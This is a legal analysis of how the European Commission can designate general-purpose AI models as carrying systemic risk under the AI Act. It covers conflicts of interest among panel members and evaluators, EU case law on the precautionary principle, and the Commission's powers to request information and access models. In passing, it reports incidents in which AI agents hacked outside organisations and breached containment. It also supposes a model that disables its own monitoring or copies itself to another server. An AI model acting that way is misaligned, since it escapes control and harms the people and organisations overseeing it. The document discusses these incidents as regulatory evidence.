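Panel members can prepare a qualified alert on their own initiative. The panel adopts an alert by a simple majority of its members, or 31 votes if all 60 places are filled. The AI Office then has two weeks to process the alert and decides whether to take measures, such as requesting information or evaluating the model. If it does, the panel's secretariat appoints a rapporteur and two contributors to advise on them. The AI Office runs the secretariat together with the Commission's Joint Research Centre.

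Conflicts of interest make a majority harder to reach. If ten members stood aside, an alert would still need 31 votes, but only 50 people could vote. Under *D & A Pharma*, the ten would have to stay out of the discussion as well as the vote. The Commission might argue that one conflicted member among 60 has little influence, and the expert groups in the medicines cases were much smaller. But that argument is close to the one about collective decisions that the Court of Justice rejected.

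The panel's rules of procedure must also provide for a silence procedure, in which members who do not object count as agreeing. This is convenient for routine business but would be unwise for an alert, since a provider could argue that most of the panel had never considered the evidence.

A flawed alert need not ruin a designation if the Commission has enough evidence that does not depend on it.

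### The rules for evaluators the Commission appoints

The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. Under Article 3 of the European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, it must take the following into account when it assesses their independence:

- shared ownership, governance, management, personnel or resources;
- previous appointments to carry out evaluations for the Commission;
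- contracts with the provider concerned, or with any other provider, over at least the 12 months before the evaluation.

The second item is presumably there because an evaluator that depends on the Commission for work may want to please it. None of these factors automatically excludes an expert, but the Act still requires independence from any provider, and experts must remain independent throughout their appointment and declare their interests.

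The provider may object by submitting "reasoned observations", and the Commission can end the appointment if these "manifestly and unequivocally prove" that the expert does not meet the criteria. Oddly, "serious doubt" is enough if the expert's circumstances have changed materially since the appointment, so a new conflict of interest is easier to act on than an old one the provider has uncovered.

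Applying the higher threshold could lead to a designation being annulled. Suppose a provider shows that a rival paid the evaluator's director for advice eight months earlier, but cannot find out what the advice was about. This might not "unequivocally" prove a lack of independence, so the Commission could keep the evaluator. The General Court, however, would ask only whether a legitimate doubt remained, and might annul the designation on the same facts. In *D & A Pharma*, the Court of Justice held that EMA had to apply its conflict policy in line with the Charter, even though the company had not challenged the policy itself. The Commission would likewise have to interpret its own regulation in line with the Charter.

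### Who pays the evaluator?

An evaluator that has worked for the provider is more likely to be biased in the provider's favour. If such an evaluator finds the model dangerous, the provider has little basis for alleging bias, unless perhaps the two parted on bad terms.

Payment of an expert by a rival is a more serious problem. Designation brings costs and bad publicity, which may help competitors, though it does not keep a model off the market as a refusal keeps out a drug. General-purpose models also compete more widely than medicines do. A business can use almost any of them to draft emails or write code, so nearly every provider is a potential rival of every other.

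The Commission might argue that an evaluator with five AI companies as clients has no reason to harm any one of them. EMA's conflict policy contained a similar idea, that a large number of competing drugs dilutes an expert's interest in each. The Court of Justice left open whether the policy's rules on rival products were too lenient, so the argument would be risky. It also fits badly with Article 3, which counts contracts with any provider.

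Evaluators' own proposals are less strict on this point. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators that are not owned or governed by AI companies, have no other significant business with them, and accept no payment that depends on the evaluators' findings. These conditions allow an ordinary evaluation fee, so an evaluator could meet them all and still have a contract that counts against it under Article 3.

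Article 3 would not apply if the Commission merely relied on a published report that an AI company had paid an evaluator to write. The report would be ordinary evidence, and a court would treat the payment as relevant to its reliability.

Industry money can also reach experts indirectly. *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, a paper by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), argues that AI companies have invested so heavily in think tanks and universities that the Commission cannot manage the panel's conflicts of interest. It predicts that providers will win challenges if the panel is not objectively impartial. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a similar dispute over a UN panel's links to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic.

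*Pharma Mar* suggests that EU judges would not disqualify a professor because an AI company had given money to another department of the same university. A company grant that pays for the professor's own laboratory is much harder to defend.

### A panel member who wants strict AI rules

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist on the panel, has long argued in public for strict rules on advanced AI. A provider would probably fail if it claimed that nobody with such views can judge its model fairly, because the panel's independence rules are mainly about ties to providers, and an expert with a general opinion on AI policy gains nothing from the designation of a particular model. Excluding everyone who has taken a public position on AI risk would also deprive the panel of many of the people who know most about it.

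Statements about a particular company or model are riskier. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that several civil society groups urged EU leaders to follow up the Commission's recent information requests with every available measure, up to fines and removal from the market. If a panel member publicly demanded the designation of a named model and then drafted the alert about it, the provider could reasonably say that the member had reached a conclusion before seeing the evidence. The demand could also raise a question of subjective impartiality, since it might show prejudice. The Commission could avoid the argument by having someone else draft the alert.

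### An expert who supports the alert and runs the evaluation

The Commission can appoint panel members as evaluators without a call for applications, so the same expert could vote for an alert and then test the model. Before appointing a member, the Commission must check whether the appointment would affect that member's ability to carry out current panel tasks impartially. If it would, another member takes over those tasks.

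This check does not require the Commission to ask whether an expert who has already warned that a model is dangerous can test it with an open mind. It also does not cover panel work that the expert has finished, such as an alert adopted a month earlier.

The Commission would have a reasonable defence if an expert who had warned about a model later tested it. In *D & A Pharma*, the Court of Justice distinguished between conflicts that come from a person's outside activities and cases with no such interest, and this expert may have none. But medicines law requires a new rapporteur when EMA's committee re-examines an opinion, and in *Dr August Wolff* the Court also gave weight to the fact that the two procedures in that case had the same purpose. If the Commission presented the evaluation as independent confirmation of the alert, the expert's role in both would look bad. The Commission has 60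 members to choose from, so it should rarely need to use the same expert for both.

According to the European Commission, the panel has already helped with one investigation by contributing questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. Either company might cite this if the panel later issued an alert about its models, but contributing questions does not mean that the panel had prejudged the answers.

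### A file made mostly of the provider's own tests

If the Commission relies mainly on the provider's own tests, impartiality is hardly an issue, because the provider cannot argue that its own staff were biased against it. The problem is that the tests may be unreliable. The US telecommunications agency NTIA warns that organisations may evaluate themselves more leniently than outsiders would.

This makes a provider's unfavourable results fairly convincing. If a company's own researchers report that its model broke out of a test environment, few people will suspect them of being too harsh, although companies sometimes like to advertise how powerful their models are. Favourable results deserve more suspicion. Uuk describes a letter from groups who complain that the Act's most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and who want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about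 computation and test results.

The Commission would still have to check the unfavourable results. In the titanium dioxide case, it was responsible for the mistakes of experts whose opinion it had adopted, and it would be unlikely to receive more lenient treatment for copying a company's figures.

### The AI Office's proposal for external evaluators

The AI Office is also working on requirements for the evaluators that providers hire to assess their models under the code of practice. It presented a proposal at an online workshop with experts from 19 organisations on 15 July 2026 and published a report on 21 October. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a plan to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Evaluators should have expertise in the relevant field, know how to evaluate systemic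 risks, and be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence.

The participants generally liked the proposal but raised some concerns. They suggested clarifying the scoring system and the criteria for financial and management independence. The AI Office describes the report as its current view, which may change as the field develops.

The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) states that the workshop was not meant to cover the scientific panel or the experts the Commission appoints. A provider could still use the scores in a designation case. If the Commission's own evaluator would score poorly on the independence scale, the provider would ask why the Commission held companies to a higher standard than itself. If the AI Office turned the proposal into published guidelines, it would also have to follow them within their scope, as EMA had to follow its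 guidelines on expert groups.

Scoring has a weakness if points for skill can offset a lack of independence, because a highly skilled evaluator with a large contract from a rival might still score well overall. Under *D & A Pharma*, expertise does not excuse a serious conflict of interest.

### Would strict rules exclude the people who are qualified?

The evaluation of advanced AI models is a young field, and many of the people who are good at it have worked for AI companies or accepted funding from them. Strict independence rules might leave the Commission with evaluators who are not very competent, which would also cause problems in court. In *Pfizer*, the General Court required scientific advice to be excellent and transparent as well as independent, and the Munich microscope decision was held invalid partly because the experts lacked the relevant knowledge.

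Under the Court of Justice's rulings, a shortage of experts can justify overlooking a distant link to industry, but not a close one. In *Pharma Mar*, the risk of a shortage was a reason not to exclude all university hospital staff. In *D & A Pharma*, the Court refused to let EMA accept weak safeguards "on the pretext of wishing to maximise the number of experts available". The two rulings are compatible because the professors' employer in *Pharma Mar* had only a small commercial unit, whereas the expert in *D & A Pharma* was personally running a rival's trial.

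The Commission could also grade conflicts of interest by risk. EMA assigns a risk level to each expert's declaration of interests, according to the European Ombudsman. EMA's policy then sets restrictions based on the expert's interest and role. Article 68 requires the AI Office to set up its own procedures for managing conflicts, so EU judges would probably allow it some discretion. The Office could not, however, waive the requirement that experts be independent from providers.

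People with conflicts of interest can still be useful as witnesses. EMA's policy allows people with current financial interests in the industry to appear as expert witnesses. The AI panel can also hold hearings with stakeholders, but it must make their participation and conclusions public. An engineer under contract to an AI company could explain how a model behaves with certain tools and then leave before the panel deliberates.

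The shortage is likely to be worse for evaluators than for the panel. The Commission found 60 panel members under the existing rules, but it may struggle to find an organisation that can run large evaluations and has had no AI company as a client for a year. It could ask AI Office staff to do the decisive tests, or wait until a suitable evaluator is free. Either option may cause delay or reduce the quality of the tests, but a serious conflict of interest could lead the Court to annul the whole decision. In *Dr August Wolff*, the Court of Justice annulled the restrictions without asking whether a different rapporteur would have recommended the same ones.

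## Can the Commission designate a model when the science is uncertain?

Even independent and well-qualified experts may be unable to say how dangerous a model is. In such cases, the precautionary principle in EU law allows an authority to act against a risk before its existence or size has been fully proved. The Court of Justice relied on this idea in *United Kingdom v Commission* (1998) to uphold an export ban on British beef, which the Commission had imposed when scientists suspected, but had not proved, that "mad cow" disease could infect people. The EU courts worked out the limits of the principle four years later, in a case about animal feed.

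### The antibiotic ban in *Pfizer*

Farmers had given pigs and poultry the antibiotic virginiamycin for about thirty years to make them grow faster. Doctors did not use it, but in France and some other countries they used a related drug, pristinamycin, and the United States had authorised another, Synercid. These related drugs looked like possible last-resort treatments for dangerous hospital infections, because the bacteria causing these infections were becoming resistant to vancomycin, the main treatment. The worry was that bacteria in farm animals would become resistant to virginiamycin and pass that resistance to bacteria in people, and that the related drugs would then fail.

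Denmark banned the additive in January 1998, although its veterinary laboratory conceded that there was no serious threat to public health as long as Danish doctors did not use drugs from the same family. The Commission asked its Scientific Committee on Animal Nutrition (SCAN) for an opinion. In July 1998 SCAN replied that Denmark had produced no new evidence that resistance passed from animals to humans, and that the additive posed no immediate risk in Denmark. SCAN shared the general concern about resistance, but it wanted measurements of how much resistance livestock were passing on before it made a full assessment. It was convinced that no harm would occur in the meantime.

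Danish researchers then reported an experiment on the transfer of a resistance gene between bacteria in the guts of live rats. SCAN commented only that the study contained nothing new. In December 1998 the Council, which represents the national governments, banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics as feed additives. Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, asked the Court of First Instance (now the General Court) to annul the ban.

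Both sides accepted that nobody had proved that resistance to this family of drugs passed from animals to people. The court still upheld the ban in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (T-13/99, September 2002). It found that the Council had rejected SCAN's conclusion but used parts of its analysis. The Council also had the rat study and reports from several public bodies, including the World Health Organization, which had recommended that farmers stop using antibiotics as growth promoters.

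The nature of the harm mattered too. Segnana (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle*, notes that the court called resistance "a virtually irreversible phenomenon" and therefore let the Council protect medicines that doctors still rarely used. Pfizer's argument that the infections mostly struck patients with weak immune systems did not help its case, since such patients need protection most.

### What an authority needs before it acts

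Under *Pfizer*, an authority does not have to prove that a risk is real, but it may not act on "mere conjecture which has not been scientifically verified". The scientific data available when it acts must adequately support the existence of the risk. The company accused the Council of demanding "zero risk". The court agreed that an authority may not demand this, because nobody can prove that an additive will never do harm, but it did not accept that the Council had demanded it.

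The authority must obtain a scientific risk assessment, as thorough as the circumstances allow, before it makes the political decision about how much risk society should accept. The assessment must come from experts whose advice meets standards of excellence, independence and transparency.

According to the court's press release in Times Higher Education, *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals* (2002), the authority must consult the competent scientific committee even if the legislation does not require it, unless it can act on an equivalent scientific basis. SCAN's remark about the rat study did not count as a scientific opinion because SCAN had not followed its own procedure and gave no reasons. An analysis by a committee of national representatives did not count either, because that committee was not independent and did not publish its work. The court made an exception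 and excused the missing opinion because the Council already knew enough from SCAN's earlier opinion, the Danish data and Pfizer's own comments.

An authority may reject its experts' advice, but it must explain why, and its reasons must be "of a scientific level at least commensurate with" the advice. It can meet this standard with a further opinion from the same committee or with other evidence at least as strong. The court rejected the Council's argument that SCAN's opinion could have no influence on its position. But the court also held that SCAN could not decide the matter, because its members had scientific expertise but no democratic mandate.

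Scholars disagree about how demanding this is. *Taking Reasoning Seriously* (Paskalev, 2012) reports one view that *Pfizer* required so little of the EU institutions that they can usually protect their rules from review, and another that it placed too heavy a burden on them. Paskalev argues, more convincingly, that the Council had a wide choice of what to do but had to justify its choice rigorously. Paskalev adds that this burden of justification was so heavy that the institutions effectively never departed from their advisers' advice again.

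### A fungicide and three insecticides

The Court of Justice applied the precautionary principle to weaker evidence in *Gowan Comércio Internacional e Serviços Lda v Ministero della Salute* (2010). Gowan sold the fungicide fenarimol. The scientific assessment was favourable, and the Commission first proposed to approve fenarimol without restrictions. After some governments raised concerns that it might disrupt hormones, the Commission approved it for only eighteen months and a short list of crops. Gowan argued that the studies did not justify such severe restrictions.

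The Court upheld the restrictions on fenarimol. An authority may restrict a product when studies are insufficient, inconclusive or imprecise, as long as real harm to health remains likely should the risk materialise. Scientists had not yet settled how to assess effects on hormones, and the Court did not regard the concerns about fenarimol as purely hypothetical. The Court also found the restrictions compatible with legal certainty, according to InforMEA's summary of the case.

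The Regulatory Review's *European Court of Justice Fails to Scrutinize Precautionary Principle* criticises the Court for accepting the Commission's use of precaution without checking whether its analysis was sound. The criticism is fair, because the judges examined how the Commission had moved from a favourable assessment to a restriction much less closely than their predecessors had in *Pfizer*. The titanium dioxide judgment requires experts to show that they considered every relevant factor, so the Commission would be unwise to count on such lenient treatment today.

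The evidence was stronger in the dispute over insecticides and bees. In 2013 the Commission restricted imidacloprid, clothianidin and thiamethoxam after the EU's food safety agency found high risks to bees from some uses, including from dust at sowing and from residues in pollen and nectar. For other uses the agency lacked the data to reach a conclusion. Bayer and Syngenta challenged the restrictions in court in August 2013 (Bozzini and Stokes, 2018, *Court Upholds Restrictions on Neonicotinoids*). They lost at first instance in *Bayer CropScience v Commission* (2018) and a parallel case. One of Bayer's complaints was that the agency had not finished its new guidance on testing for risks to bees. The General Court held that the Commission did not have to wait for it.

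Bayer appealed and lost again in *Case C-499/18 P* (2021). The Court of Justice held that nobody can demand an exhaustive risk assessment where the precautionary principle applies, because the principle is meant for scientific uncertainty. The Commission can open a review fairly easily, but before it restricts a pesticide it must still conclude that the pesticide no longer meets the approval criteria. A Bayer spokesperson therefore overstated the ruling when telling Insurance Journal (2021) that it seemed to give the Commission "almost carte blanche" to review approvals "upon the slightest evidence".

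### Does the principle apply to an AI designation?

The treaties mention the precautionary principle only in connection with environmental policy, but EU courts have long applied it in other areas. *Pfizer* concerned an agricultural policy measure. In *Artegodan*, a case about appetite suppressants, the Court of First Instance described precaution as a general principle of EU law. Courts also usually connect precaution with the aim of a high level of protection, which the AI Act pursues. Signatories to the code of practice recognise the principle's role for systemic risks that they cannot yet assess completely with the available data.

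None of this is decisive, because the code is voluntary and its passage on precaution is about how providers assess their own models. The articles of the AI Act do not mention the principle, whereas the pesticide regulation in Bayer's case says that precaution underpins its provisions. A general principle can apply without such a statement, so the Commission could probably invoke precaution somewhere under the AI Act. A provider would do better to argue that precaution cannot replace what Article 51 requires than to argue that it does not apply at all.

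Article 51(1)(b) requires a finding of equivalent capabilities or impact. Precaution can justify how the Commission uses a power, but it does not remove the conditions for having that power. If it were enough that a model *might* have equivalent capabilities, the Commission could designate almost any large model that nobody had tested properly.

The wording of other provisions supports the provider. Under Article 90, the scientific panel may issue a qualified alert where it has "reason to suspect" that a model meets the conditions in Article 51. Suspicion is enough for a warning, but Article 52(4), which covers designation, contains no such language. EU chemicals law has a separate category for "suspected" carcinogens, in which the Commission placed titanium dioxide, but the legislature created no similar category for models suspected of having high-impact capabilities.

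Pesticide law also treats doubt differently. A pesticide may stay on the market only if it meets safety criteria, so serious doubt about its safety counts against the producer, whereas under Article 52(4) the Commission has to make the case for designation, so doubt about capability counts against the Commission. This is the main reason *Gowan* and Bayer's case help the Commission less than they first appear to.

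### Doubt about capability and doubt about harm

Uncertainty about what a model can do differs from uncertainty about the harm that would follow. Suppose evaluators establish that a model can break into well-defended company networks without help, and that it does so as well as the leading models. It may still be unclear whether criminals will use it, whether defenders will fix the flaws in time, or whether the damage would be €1 million or €1 billion. This resembles *Pfizer*, where virginiamycin was known to produce resistant bacteria in animals, but it was uncertain whether people would be harmed.

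Suppose the model solves 60 of 100 hacking tasks, while the leading models solve about 65%. The margin of error is about ten percentage points, so the model's true rate could be anywhere from 50% to 70%. The Commission cannot invoke precaution to treat a model that is possibly as good as the leading models as one that is, but it can order more tests. If the model solved 600 of 1,000 comparable tasks, the margin would shrink to about three points, and the model would probably be slightly behind. The Commission has some latitude to decide whether a small gap still counts as equivalence.

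| What is uncertain | How EU courts have treated it | What this means under Article 52(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Whether harm will follow, and how much | They accept it if scientific data support the risk (*Pfizer*, Bayer's case) | It should not prevent designation, since the Commission does not have to prove future harm |
| Whether the product has the dangerous property at all | They accepted it for a pesticide that still needed approval (*Gowan*) | Precaution probably cannot fill the gap, because equivalent capability or impact is a condition of designation |
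| Whether the experts' own study was sound | They do not accept it if the experts overlooked a relevant factor (titanium dioxide) | The Commission must correct the study or rely on other evidence |

So the courts are most tolerant of scientific uncertainty about whether harm will occur, but the Commission does not have to show that a particular model will cause a disaster. The legislature has already decided that models with high-impact capabilities deserve closer supervision.

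Precaution would be more useful against a provider that claims an exception under Article 52(2), because the provider then bears the burden. If the evidence leaves real doubt about whether the model's good behaviour will last, the Commission can reasonably resolve that doubt in favour of safety. The provider's legal position is then close to that of a pesticide producer. Precaution could also help the Commission justify choosing to designate a model once the conditions are met, because under Article 52(4) it "may" do so.

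Even where harm is the issue, the Commission needs evidence about the model in question. A theoretical argument that advanced AI systems will tend to resist human control is conjecture about any particular model. The argument is more than conjecture if evaluators have documented the model disabling its own monitoring, but they would still have to explain what that behaviour could lead to outside the test.

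Evidence about related models raises a similar problem. On the same day as *Pfizer*, the court decided *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), which concerned bacitracin zinc, another of the banned antibiotics. The institutions had not asked SCAN about it, but the court accepted the ban because the institutions knew enough about other antibiotics and the transfer of resistance. The Commission might cite *Alpharma* to defend designating a model on the basis of good test results from the same provider's earlier model. This would be risky, since two models with similar names can differ a good deal in size and training. The earlier model's results could justify testing the new one, but would rarely be enough to designate it.

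### When the experts disagree

Disagreement among scientists does not prevent the Commission from acting. The court in *Pfizer* said that judges should not decide which of two scientific views is better. Courts ask whether the Commission considered both views and had a sound basis for its choice. In practice, they do this by applying the *Tetra Laval* test to the evidence.

The Commission's position would be weakest if its own scientific panel disagreed with it. The AI Act allows the panel to advise on the classification of models, but the Commission can designate on its own initiative without an alert. If the panel advised that a model was well behind the leading ones and the Commission designated it anyway, *Pfizer* would require something like a thorough AI Office evaluation of abilities the panel had not considered, with an explanation of why the results outweighed the panel's reasons.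 Citing public concern or worrying news stories would not be enough.

If the panel had given no advice, a provider could argue that the Commission should have asked for it, since the panel is the expert body the legislature created for this field. The Commission would reply that an equivalent scientific basis is enough under *Pfizer*. An independent outside evaluation might qualify. An internal assessment by AI Office staff is less likely to, because the court in *Pfizer* wanted independent and transparent advice, and the Office also prepares the decision. The Commission could avoid this argument by consulting the panel, which cannot veto a designation.

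A divided panel could pass an alert by 31 votes to 29. If the Commission followed the alert, it would not have to give equally scientific reasons, because that requirement applies when it rejects the panel's opinion. It would still have to examine all the relevant evidence. If the 29 dissenters had pointed out that the tests gave the model the answers by mistake, the substance of that objection would matter far more than how many members raised it. If they merely gave the same results less weight, a short reply should be enough.

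The Commission's 2000 communication on the precautionary principle says that decision-makers should take account of a minority scientific view if its supporters are credible. A provider could use this passage to demand that the Commission respond to dissenting scientists. The Commission could also rely on it if, for instance, 25 members of the panel supported an alert that failed to reach a majority. It could investigate their concerns and designate the model based on what it found, but it should not present the failed alert as the panel's view.

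Providers will also bring their own experts. In *Case C-616/17* (2019), which concerned weedkiller, the Court of Justice held that authorities must use the most reliable data and the latest international research, and must not always give the most weight to studies from the company seeking approval. The Commission therefore does not have to accept a provider's tests just because they outnumber the others, but it also cannot reject them just because of who paid for them.

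### Proportionality

A precautionary measure must also be proportionate, which means that it must suit its aim, go no further than necessary, and not impose burdens that are excessive compared with its benefits. In *Pfizer*, the court found that a complete ban on the additive met this test, given the need to protect human health. In June 1999, the court's president had already refused to suspend the ban because economic interests could not outweigh public health, according to the Court of First Instance's *Press Release No 48/99* (1999).

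A designation should be easier to defend, since it leaves the model on the market and mainly adds the safety duties in Article 55. These duties suit a risk that nobody fully understands, because they produce more information about it. They would burden a small company that had released its model free of charge more than a provider with an established safety team. The small company might argue that the Commission should have asked for information or run an evaluation first. That argument would be strong if a few weeks of testing could have settled the main uncertainty, but much weaker if the model was already causing incidents.

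The Commission cannot assume that a precautionary measure is proportionate, as the General Court showed in another case about bees. On the day it ruled against Bayer in 2018, the court annulled most of the restrictions on a different insecticide, fipronil, in *BASF Agro v Commission* (T-584/13). The Commission had promised in its 2000 communication to examine the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting before it took precautionary measures. It had not done so for fipronil. The communication did not require a full economic study, but the court held that the Commission had to make some assessment.

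If the Commission invokes precaution to strengthen a doubtful case, it takes on the promises in the communication. A provider can then ask where the Commission compared the consequences of designating the model with those of not designating it. The Commission can argue that the communication does not apply when it bases a designation on ordinary findings about capability. Precaution would add little to a finding of equivalent capability, so the Commission would often do better not to mention it.

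### Keeping the decision under review

A measure based on incomplete science should last only as long as the uncertainty that justified it. The Council described the antibiotic ban as an interim measure, and the regulation required the Commission to re-examine it before the end of 2000 in light of new research. The Commission planned to start reviewing new evidence on the bee insecticides within two years of restricting them. Review can also go against the company. The EU ended the use of all antibiotics as growth promoters in 2006, and in 2018 the Commission extended the restrictions on the three insecticides to all outdoor uses.

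If a designation under the AI Act rested partly on precaution, a court would probably allow the Commission only narrow discretion to refuse a provider's request for reassessment. Suppose the Commission designated a model because nobody could tell whether its safeguards would survive further training, and three independent teams later showed that they did. The Commission would have to consider the new results, but it could keep the designation if the model's capabilities justified it.

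Evidence about AI models also goes out of date much faster than evidence about pesticides, because the leading models used for comparison keep improving. The Commission could therefore name the main uncertainties in its decision and set a date for new tests. It can repeal the designation without waiting for the provider's request, since EU institutions can generally repeal their own decisions.

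## How is the evidence obtained, and how much must the provider see?

To designate a model below the compute threshold, the Commission needs evidence about that particular model. It can ask the provider for information and test the model. In court, the provider may argue that the Commission had no power to collect some of this evidence, or never gave the provider a proper chance to answer it.

### Requests for information

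According to the European Commission's *Article 91*, the Commission may ask a provider for the documentation it must keep under the Act, and for anything else needed to assess whether the provider complies. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, what information the Commission wants, the deadline and the possible fines. The scientific panel can also ask the Commission to request information it needs for its work. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, at least a third of the panel's members, or 20 of the 60 experts, must agree to this.

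For a model without systemic risk status, the documentation covers the easily measured criteria in Annex XIII, such as the number of parameters and the computation used for training. The Act requires a detailed account of evaluations and their results only from providers of models with systemic risk. The provider may therefore have no test results to give the Commission.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, they were titled "Simple request for information", and providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about Article 55. In EU competition law, a company may decline to answer a "simple" request and risks a fine only if its answer is misleading, but Article 91 obliges AI providers to supply the information. Competition law does suggest one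 limit. Under the 1989 *Orkem* judgment, the Commission can demand facts and documents but cannot make a company admit to an infringement.

OpenAI and Anthropic received requests about the incidents in which their agents hacked outside organisations. Constantin reports that both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office considered these insufficient. The scientific panel contributed questions to the requests after a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control, whether people can still monitor advanced models, and models that improve themselves. According to the European Commission, the companies had to describe every case in which a model breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed in their risk assessment and their safety and security practices. Uuk says the Commission also asked about reports that new models are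 becoming technically harder to monitor.

The AI Office has few people to read such replies and run its own tests. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, reports that the Office had more than 140 staff before its enforcement powers began, including over 40 in the AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. Stan gave a figure of 36 for the evaluation unit in July, and the difference is perhaps because the figures are from different dates. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also provides support, and Anthropic has offered ENISA access to its Mythos model. A court would not accept a staff shortage as an excuse for a gap in the evidence.

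### Access to the model

The Commission's second power is to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, which took effect on 10 August 2026 according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, describes how far the access can go. The Commission can ask for:

- an application programming interface (API), the connection through which customers' software normally uses a model;
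- internal access, the source code and the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training;
- the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while using it.

This can include everything the provider's own employees have. The provider must also make sure technical restrictions, such as a slow connection, do not seriously hamper the evaluation.

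The level of access affects what a test can prove. Through an ordinary API, evaluators test the model together with its safeguards, so a refusal to write hacking software may show only that a filter works. With the weights, they can train the model further and see what it does when it no longer refuses. The provider may then object that the evaluators tested a different model from the one it sells, so the Commission should record every change to the model.

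The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging that would record the evaluators' activity, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. This stops the provider from collecting the test questions and training its next model on them, but it also leaves the provider without its own record. If evaluators report that the model copied itself to another server, the provider can check this only against the Commission's logs. A missing log would therefore weaken the Commission's case more than usual, since the judges could not verify the result either.

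A decision requesting access must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons. In a competition case with similar requirements, *HeidelbergCement* (C-247/14 P, 2016), the Court of Justice annulled a long request for information to a cement company because the Commission had explained its suspicions too vaguely. If the Commission demanded a model's weights, it would be much better to explain that incident reports suggest unusual hacking ability, and that the API's filters prevent evaluators from measuring it, than to say only that it is investigating systemic risk.

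### Can the Commission test a model it has not yet classified?

The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a model for two purposes. Under point (a), it may assess whether the provider complies with the Act, if the answers to its information requests are insufficient. Under point (b), it may investigate the systemic risks of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Before either evaluation, it must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

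Read literally, point (b) does not cover a model that the Commission is still thinking of designating. The Commission would need test results to designate the model, but could not demand access to run the tests until it had designated it.

The Commission's best route is a qualified alert, which the scientific panel can issue on suspicion alone, and a court would probably accept it. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the Commission may use its investigative powers after an alert "for the purpose of assessing the matter". The provider could reply that these powers are still subject to their own limits, so an alert does not extend Article 92 to unclassified models. But then the Commission could hardly investigate the suspicion that prompted the alert. Mishcon's *Recital 163* also supports the Commission, since it mentions investigations as a follow-up to alerts about models that might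 qualify. The drafters also used "with systemic risk" loosely elsewhere, because every alert must name a contact at the provider of the model "with systemic risk", even if the alert only raises a suspicion.

Without an alert, the Commission would have to rely on the compliance power in point (a). A provider whose model has high-impact capabilities must notify the Commission, so testing for those capabilities is a way to check whether the provider broke that duty. This argument is reasonable, but it works only for models that may meet Article 51(1)(a). A provider has no duty to notify the Commission of a model that could be designated only by a Commission decision under Article 51(1)(b), so there would be no breach of that duty to look for. All providers have documentation duties, but weeks of hacking tests are an implausible way to check whether a provider has met them.

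The Commission can sometimes obtain evidence without special powers, by downloading a model whose weights are public, buying access to a commercial one, or accepting access that the provider offers. But with ordinary commercial access, the safeguards stay on, the provider may log the tests, and its terms of use may forbid some of them.

### Evidence gathered without a legal basis

The AI Act does not specify what happens to the results of an unlawful evaluation. Competition law again provides the closest comparison. The Court of Justice stated in *Roquette Frères* (C-94/00, 2002) that if a court annuls an inspection decision, the Commission may not use documents obtained in that inspection as evidence of an infringement. A court would probably treat the results of an unlawful model evaluation the same way.

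Evidence can also be unusable because the Commission collected it for another purpose. In *Dow Benelux* (85/87, 1989), the Court held that the Commission may use information from an inspection only for the purpose it had stated. If it comes across signs of something else by chance, it may open a new investigation. In *Deutsche Bahn* (C-583/13 P, 2015), the Commission inspected the German railway company over electricity prices, but told its inspectors beforehand about a separate complaint concerning rail terminals. They found documents about the terminals, and the Commission ordered further inspections. The Court annulled the decisions ordering those inspections because the inspectors had not found the documents by chance.

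The AI Office could make the same mistake if it demanded access to check a provider's documentation and told the evaluators to look for signs of deception. Replies to Article 91 requests raise a milder version of the problem. The Commission asks for them to assess compliance, so a provider might object if the Commission later based a designation on them. The Commission could answer that both procedures belong to the same Act and concern the same risks. It could also reduce the doubt by asking for the important facts again for the purpose of designation, if the Act allows that.

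The provider should challenge an unlawful access decision promptly, because the time limit for suing will probably have passed by the time the Commission issues the designation. Even a successful challenge may not help much, because the Commission can often repeat a test on a model that is still available, whereas documents taken unlawfully from an office are hard to replace.

### Which procedural rights apply to a designation?

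Article 41 of the EU Charter, which guarantees impartial treatment, also gives a company the right to be heard before the authority takes an individual measure that would harm it. Under the same article, the company may see its file, subject to legitimate confidentiality and business secrecy, and the authority must give reasons for its decision.

The European Commission's regulation of July 2026 sets out these rights in detail for proceedings that may end in a fine. The Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, not counting evidence in annexes. The provider gets all the documents mentioned in those findings, with business secrets and other confidential information removed. A small number of named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can generally see the rest of the file without redactions. They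 may not work for the provider or pass on what they read, and the Commission can require them to read it on its own premises. Internal documents of the Commission and the scientific panel are not disclosed.

None of these safeguards expressly covers designation. Article 52(4) does not mention a hearing or a period for replying, and the 2026 regulation applies the safeguards only to fines. However, the regulation's general rule on deadlines is broader. It requires the Commission to take account of the right to be heard whenever it sets a deadline under the AI Act, and allows it to extend the deadline at the provider's reasoned request.

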